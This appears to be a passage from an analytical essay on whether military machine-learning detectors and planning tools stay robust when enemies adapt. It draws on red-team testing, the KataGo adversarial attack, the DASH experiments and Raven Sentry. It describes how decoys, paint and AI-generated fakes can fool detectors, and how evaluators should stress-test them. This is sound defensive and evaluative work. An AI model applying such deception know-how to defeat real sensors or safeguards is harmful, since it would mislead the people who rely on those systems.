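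Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Suppose 10% of one detector's alarms are wrong and its operators, who are used to mistakes, catch 80% of them, so two alarms in 100 lead to a wrong strike. Suppose a better detector is wrong in only 4% of its alarms, but its operators have relaxed and catch only 25% of the mistakes. Then three alarms in 100 lead to a wrong strike. If those operators caught 60%, the better detector would be safer. To find out which detector is safer, a military has to test each one together with its operators.

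Pfaff's proposal relies on "fit", which is hard to measure and which a contractor could claim for almost anything. He compares a command staff to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison works for missed opportunities, but not for a mistaken strike on a school. Testers could still measure some of what he wants. In an exercise, they could change the enemy's vehicles without warning and record how long the staff took to stop trusting the detector, how many false targets they approved in the meantime and how long they took to get a working replacement.

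In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest a simpler approach for commanders, which is to ask what a system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions and how its operators understand its output. They give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston but would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. They want developers to test systems in different conditions and tell users where the systems do badly, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

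### Rewriting "95% accurate"

If one object in 20 is a vehicle, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. A useful robustness claim must therefore include much more than accuracy. The example below is for an imaginary tank detector and uses invented figures.

| Part of the claim | What it might state |
|---|---|
| Task and conditions | Finds tanks in daytime drone video, from 1,000 to 2,000 metres up, over open farmland without snow |
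| Ordinary performance | Finds 85% of tanks, measured on 400 tanks, and flags 4% of other objects |
| Date of data | Training pictures end on 31 August, and all test pictures are from September |
| Opponent's permitted actions | A red team had two weeks, saw the detector's results after each attempt, and could use nets, paint and 40 decoys for every 100 tanks, but no jamming |
| Performance against that opponent | Finds 60% of tanks, and flags 90% of decoys |
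| Calibration | Of alarms with 80–90% confidence, 84% were right in ordinary conditions and 55% against the red team |
| Retraining lag | 12 days in the last exercise, from the red team's change to a tested update in the field |
| On failure | Operators check 50 alarms a week and go back to searching by eye if fewer than 28 are right |
| Expiry | 1 December, or earlier if the enemy uses a new disguise |

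A commander can use this to estimate what share of alarms will be correct in a particular place. If one object in ten is a tank, about 70% of ordinary alarms will be correct. If one in 100 is a tank, 18% will be. With the red team's decoys and one tank for every nine ordinary objects, 45% of alarms will be correct.

The opponent's permitted actions are the easiest part of a robustness claim to get wrong. The claim should also list what the red team was not allowed to do. In Millennium Challenge, for example, the red team was not allowed to switch off its radars. The red team also has to attack the model after its last round of retraining, as KataGo's attackers did.

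If a model withstands every red-team attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks the team tried. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An enemy also needs to find a good trick only once, because he can then use it every day.

Testers should report calibration separately for each condition, because a model that is well calibrated in one condition can be as overconfident in another as the Air Force's target-recognition program was. Alalawi (2026) notes in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* that people often treat intrusion detectors' confidence scores as probabilities without checking them.

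The weekly check in the table is quick and works fairly well. If 70% of alarms are still right, the number of correct alarms will fall below 28 out of 50 by chance only once or twice in 100 weeks. If the share has dropped to 45%, the check will detect the drop about nine times in ten. But it can't reveal tanks the detector missed, since those raise no alarm. So operators also need to search some video by eye without seeing the detector's boxes, which takes far longer.

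The 2023 directive requires an autonomous weapon that can't stay within its limits of time, place and other conditions to end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises organisations that use machine learning for computer security to combine it with other kinds of tools and safeguards. A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a camera and a heat sensor each miss 10% of tanks independently, only 1% of tanks get past both. If the same kind of cover defeats both sensors, as many as 10% can.

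The people who use the detector need the whole claim, but the enemy must not get it. If he learns that the claim holds only without snow, he can attack when it snows, and he can use the red team's results to work out how to fool the detector. An army therefore has good reason to keep the full claim secret, and the public may see only the 95% figure.

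## Does the failure of information dominance carry over to machine learning?

A single accuracy figure for a military model leaves out the enemy, much as the promises of information dominance did in the 1990s. Several critics of military AI make this comparison. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, treats network-centric warfare as a cautionary tale and repeats a commentator's remark that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, see automated targeting as the product of decades of theorising about information dominance. The argument behind the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

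1. Information dominance failed because enemies adapted.
2. Systems that learn depend on past data.
3. Enemies can adapt to these systems too.
4. Claims that such systems are robust therefore deserve the same doubt.

### Why information dominance fell short

Enemy adaptation explains much of the failure, as in Kosovo, Millennium Challenge and Afghanistan. But no enemy caused the slow relays that helped leave Colonel Marcone uninformed at his bridge, or the hours that Lindsay's colleagues spent reconciling databases. Parts of the network, such as the Rover receiver, also worked well.

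Information dominance fell short for several reasons, and its supporters had allowed too little for an enemy who adapts. That is a reason to be wary of how people make claims like theirs, but it doesn't show that a technology fails whenever an enemy can adapt to it. Armies adapted to the machine gun by spreading out and taking cover, but they kept using machine guns.

### Prediction, data and judgment

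*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) explains what learned systems need from their data. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what kind of vehicle is under a net. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose a detector gives a 70% chance that a vehicle is a rocket launcher and a 30% chance that it is a bus. If a commander thinks hitting a bus is as bad as hitting a launcher is good, he should fire if the chance of a launcher is above 50%. If he thinks hitting a bus is nine times as bad, he should fire only if that chance is above 90%. The prediction is the same in both cases, and a better detector wouldn't help him decide how bad hitting a bus would be.

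Goldfarb and Lindsay expect good data and sound judgment to become more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier, because prediction depends on both. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) adds that both may be harder to get in war than in business. Their 2020 essay sorts military tasks by how good the available data and judgment are.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
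|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Software has the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and software work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

This is a sensible guide to where an army should start, but an enemy can move a task from the left column to the right. Ukraine's five million labelled frames provide plenty of data on green trucks but perhaps little on striped ones. A logistics model may have years of records on how long a lorry takes to reach a depot, but none from after the enemy has destroyed a bridge on the route. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this, writing that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". They conclude that even junior soldiers will need to judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable,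 and to reprogram systems when unforeseen problems arise.

Software relied on assumptions about the enemy before it learned from data. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) discusses the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas objected that programmers had to assume what enemy missiles and decoys would be like, and that the enemy could change some of this on the day of battle. Those programmers wrote their rules by hand. Learned systems also depend on the past, as do staff officers, who rely on what enemies did last time. An army needs to know which of these options would let it detect soonest that the past no longer applies.

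### Explaining an odd event

A person can sometimes notice this from a single odd event, by asking what would explain it. Philosophers call this reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Induction, by contrast, draws a general pattern from many cases. The CIA's *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) calls abduction the most common kind of inference in intelligence work.

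Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command requires abduction while machine learning relies on induction, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction. Blue's analysts reasoned abductively in Millennium Challenge when they guessed that Red's flights over water were practice for an attack. A program that only counted past cases would have found flights but no attacks, and might have rated the next flight harmless.

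*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old, apocryphal story about the Vietnam War that illustrates a similar point. People feed a computer all their data on the war and ask when they will win. The computer runs for a weekend, then prints a card saying that they won in 1965.

Part of Hunter and Bowen's case is now out of date. They were writing about "narrow" AI, and said in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction. By 2026, language models routinely do something very like abduction. When a programmer asks why software crashes, a model can suggest a cause, run a test, and suggest another if the test rules out the first. Floridi et al. (2025) deny that this is real abduction, because such models reproduce patterns of explanation from human writing and can't verify what they produce. They may be right about the mechanism. But a commander mainly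 needs to know how often the explanations are correct, and testers can measure that without settling what kind of logic produced them.

Slow feedback is a more serious problem. A model repairing software can test a guess in seconds, but Blue's analysts learned whether they were right only when the missiles arrived. An enemy can also stage an odd event so that the most plausible explanation is wrong. Human analysts have the same difficulty, so a model's record has to be compared with theirs.

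Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, and they cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain such problems. This objection is weak because there is no reason to think people can solve every case either, and players can win without doing so. Programs already win at fog-of-war chess without solving every case.

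Hughes made a related claim in 2020, that AI would look for statistical correlations where a person would ask why someone else had acted. He cited a RAND war game in which human players withdrew forces to calm a crisis and machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. His claim is out of date as a description of what software can produce, because today's language models can readily suggest why a general might withdraw. It is still unknown whether a model would interpret a real withdrawal correctly, and the war game can't settle this because it predates these models.

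Claims that AI lacks the necessary data have held up better than claims that it lacks the necessary ability. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate strategic surprise, partly because the necessary data are often unavailable, corrupted or faked. A more capable model would learn more from the available reports, but it couldn't find a plan that the enemy's leader had told nobody about.

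An article in War on the Rocks is far more optimistic about AI in command and argues that advanced systems should shape decisions even at the strategic level. Its concern is instead that commanders will have to carry out brilliant strategies they can't understand. An enemy who plants false reports makes this worse, because a commander who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan will find it hard to tell whether the plan is brilliant or based on one of those reports.

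### Better fakes and what they cost

AI may also help the side that is hiding. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that an army can study its own forces in as much detail as it likes, while its enemy must learn about them from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They describe a method in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, and each uses the other's results to improve. They suggest that armies could use such methods to build "fog of war machines", programs that plan decoys, false radio traffic and the positions of real equipment to confuse the enemy's sensors.

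The hider knows his own tanks but usually not the enemy's detector, so a fake that fools his own detector may not fool the enemy's. The ring attack that beat KataGo, for example, won only a few percent of its games against two other Go programs. A program can quickly draw a thousand false tanks, but somebody has to build each physical decoy and give it the right heat and radar reflection. False messages and documents are much easier to produce, so the argument is stronger for them.

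Geist and Blumenthal also explain why commanders have often hesitated to use deception. It takes effort and resources away from the fight, and if the enemy sees through it, the army is worse off than if it had not tried. Suppose an army can have either 50 guns, or 40 guns and 50 decoys, and the enemy can destroy 25 objects. Without decoys, 25 guns survive. If the decoys fool the enemy completely, he destroys about 11 guns and 29 survive. If he recognises every decoy, only 15 survive. For the decoys to save guns on average, they must fool the enemy more than 72% of the time. If the army gives up only five guns for the 50 decoys, the threshold falls to 38%.

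Hughes expects AI to add to the fog of war in another way, by putting a second kind of decision-maker on the battlefield. An officer who moves troops forward to show determination must consider how the enemy's commander and software will interpret the move, and how his own software will respond. Even two capable systems can misinterpret each other's actions, and they may act before anyone has time to explain.

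### The case for learned systems

The network of 1999 mostly carried data, so a decoy that fooled its sensors once would fool them again unless people changed the equipment or the procedures. The most important difference with machine learning is that engineers can retrain a model on such a mistake and send the new version to every compatible weapon, as Ukrainian developers do with their drones.

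Parnas's own evidence supports it. He wrote that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought missile defence was hopeless partly because a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, but there is plenty of time for them in a war that lasts years.

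Retraining still requires somebody to discover that an earlier target was a decoy. It can also fail against the next trick, as it did for the Go program KataGo after nine rounds. Retraining is good evidence that learned systems can get beyond their old data, but it doesn't show how well a model will work before anyone has retrained it.

Watts argued that friction is relative, and supporters of machine learning can say the same of a model, which only has to be better than what the enemy has. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) takes a similar view. Suppose an army's model finds 80% of the enemy's guns each day until paint and decoys cut that to 30%, while the enemy finds 10% of the army's guns. If the two sides are otherwise equal, the army should still win the artillery duel. That is a good reason to buy the model, but an army that planned on finding 80% of the guns would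 be making the mistake McMaster warned about.

Some commanders already report large benefits. According to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that a tool his service used in the 2026 campaign against Iran had saved many aircraft. His claim would be much stronger evidence with figures on losses with and without the tool.

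### People against software in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has compared human planners with software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first, in April 2025, officials said machine support had made decisions faster and better (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

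In the second, that summer, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

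A Space Force general who took part was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software needed about eight seconds where people needed 16 minutes, but that some of its plans wouldn't have worked, such as those that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Such faults may be easy to fix. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

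In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and the software tools each drew up whole courses of action, such as an airstrike with its refuelling and jamming support. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans. The tools could produce plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

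The experiment's design favoured the software in several ways, as its director explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. They used unclassified approximations of the real networks and data so that the companies could take part, and these were also unfamiliar to the military staff. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot some of what they had read, while the company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software.

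The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the human planners in general, so the best human team may have done much better than 48% and the average tool much worse than 97%. Drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. But the conditions weren't entirely unfair, because people in war are often tired, face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read.

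All of this took place in a simulation, with people adding the effects of weather by hand. The published accounts don't describe an opponent who saw the plans unfold and changed his own. The documents included the probability that each missile would defeat a given target, and an enemy can change that probability. If they had listed the Excalibur shell's 55% hit rate from January 2023, two shells would have had an 80% chance of at least one hit. At the 6% rate of that August, the chance would have been 12%, but a plan based on the January rate would still have looked sound.

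A human planner with the same table would have made the same mistake. Once somebody had corrected the table, the software could have redone the plan in a minute, while people might have needed 19 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that software can replan quickly, but we can't tell from it whether people or software would have noticed sooner that the shells were missing.

Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on a further round in September 2026. This time the rules of engagement changed while the players were working, and the organisers gave them ambiguous problems and drew on game theory, according to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. These changes bring the test closer to war, but Henley gives no scores comparing people with software.

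### Forecasting attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry, an earlier American system, made forecasts about a real enemy. Spahr (2024), who was chief of staff for intelligence at NATO's headquarters in Kabul until July 2020, describes it in *Raven Sentry*. As troops left Afghanistan, the headquarters had fewer informants, aircraft and analysts to warn of attacks on district and provincial centres, so the Raven Sentry team wanted software to do part of that work.

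Analysts began with attacks that the press had reported. They collected commercial satellite pictures and social media posts from the several weeks before each attack and labelled possible warning signs, such as movement along a known insurgent route. The finished system searched for similar signs and usually issued a warning only when several appeared together. It also adjusted the risk for weather and moonlight, since attacks were more likely when the temperature was above about 4 °C, less than 30% of the moon was lit and it wasn't raining.

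In testing, its warnings matched more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, mostly with over 48 hours' notice. By October 2020, analysts put its accuracy at about 70%. Spahr doesn't define accuracy or say how many false alarms there were, though the team accepted some to miss fewer attacks. The value of a 70% score also depends on how common attacks were. One sample warning covered 12 days, from 1 to 12 July. If insurgents attack a centre at random about every ten days, 70% of 12-day periods will include an attack, so 70% accuracy would be no better than guessing. If they attack about every 60 days, only 18% of such periods will include one, and 70% would be impressive.

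The team also found that some insurgent habits had hardly changed in more than 30 years. Some attacks took place at the same locations and time of year as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s, with similar groups and identical weapons. Enemies can adapt, but terrain, weather and supplies limit them, and they have little reason to drop a habit that nobody is exploiting. If the Taliban had learned that a bright moon lowered the risk score, they could have attacked on bright nights, but would have lost the cover of darkness.

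Spahr nonetheless expects enemies to learn to trick such systems and corrupt their data, "often with simple, common-sense solutions". Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to spoil the view from American aircraft, and Vietnamese guerrillas dug tunnels. He also says that Raven Sentry needed constant work from analysts and engineers as its sources and surroundings changed. The system ran full-time for only about ten months before the war ended, and nothing in his account suggests that the Taliban knew about it. Its record is therefore evidence about an enemy who changed for his own reasons rather than to defeat the software. The Taliban's victory doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, since even accurate forecasts help only if somebody can act on them.

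### Where the two sides differ

Most supporters and critics of military AI accept that enemies adapt and that engineers can retrain a model. They disagree partly about which happens faster. Supporters point to overnight retraining, and critics point to the time it takes to notice a failure and collect new examples. Either side could be right, depending on how the enemy adapts, since new paint is much easier to notice than a good decoy.

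Geist and Blumenthal expect hiders to gain more when both sides have AI, because hiders have better data about themselves. A supporter of learned systems would reply that an enemy has to fool cameras, radar and heat sensors at the same time, and that each extra disguise takes more effort. Hiders will probably gain less with tanks, which are hard to fake convincingly at close range, than with radio messages, which are easy to fake.

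The dispute over command is about whether software can explain an enemy action with no close precedent. Hunter and Bowen treat this as a question of logic, but researchers could now test it. They could give experienced officers and a language model the same reports from an exercise in which the red team was free to lie, ask both what the enemy was doing, and score their answers from before and after the red team changed its methods.

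Finally, critics and supporters often argue about different claims. A critic may doubt that a detector will find 95% of a particular enemy's tanks, and a supporter may reply that the army will still be better off than its opponent. The supporter may be right, but hasn't defended the 95% figure. Testers can at least check that figure by letting an opponent attack the detector. Claims about information superiority were harder to check because the theorists of the 1990s defined it partly by its success. A claim about a detector deserves about as much doubt as information dominance did until it has survived such an attack, and less afterwards.
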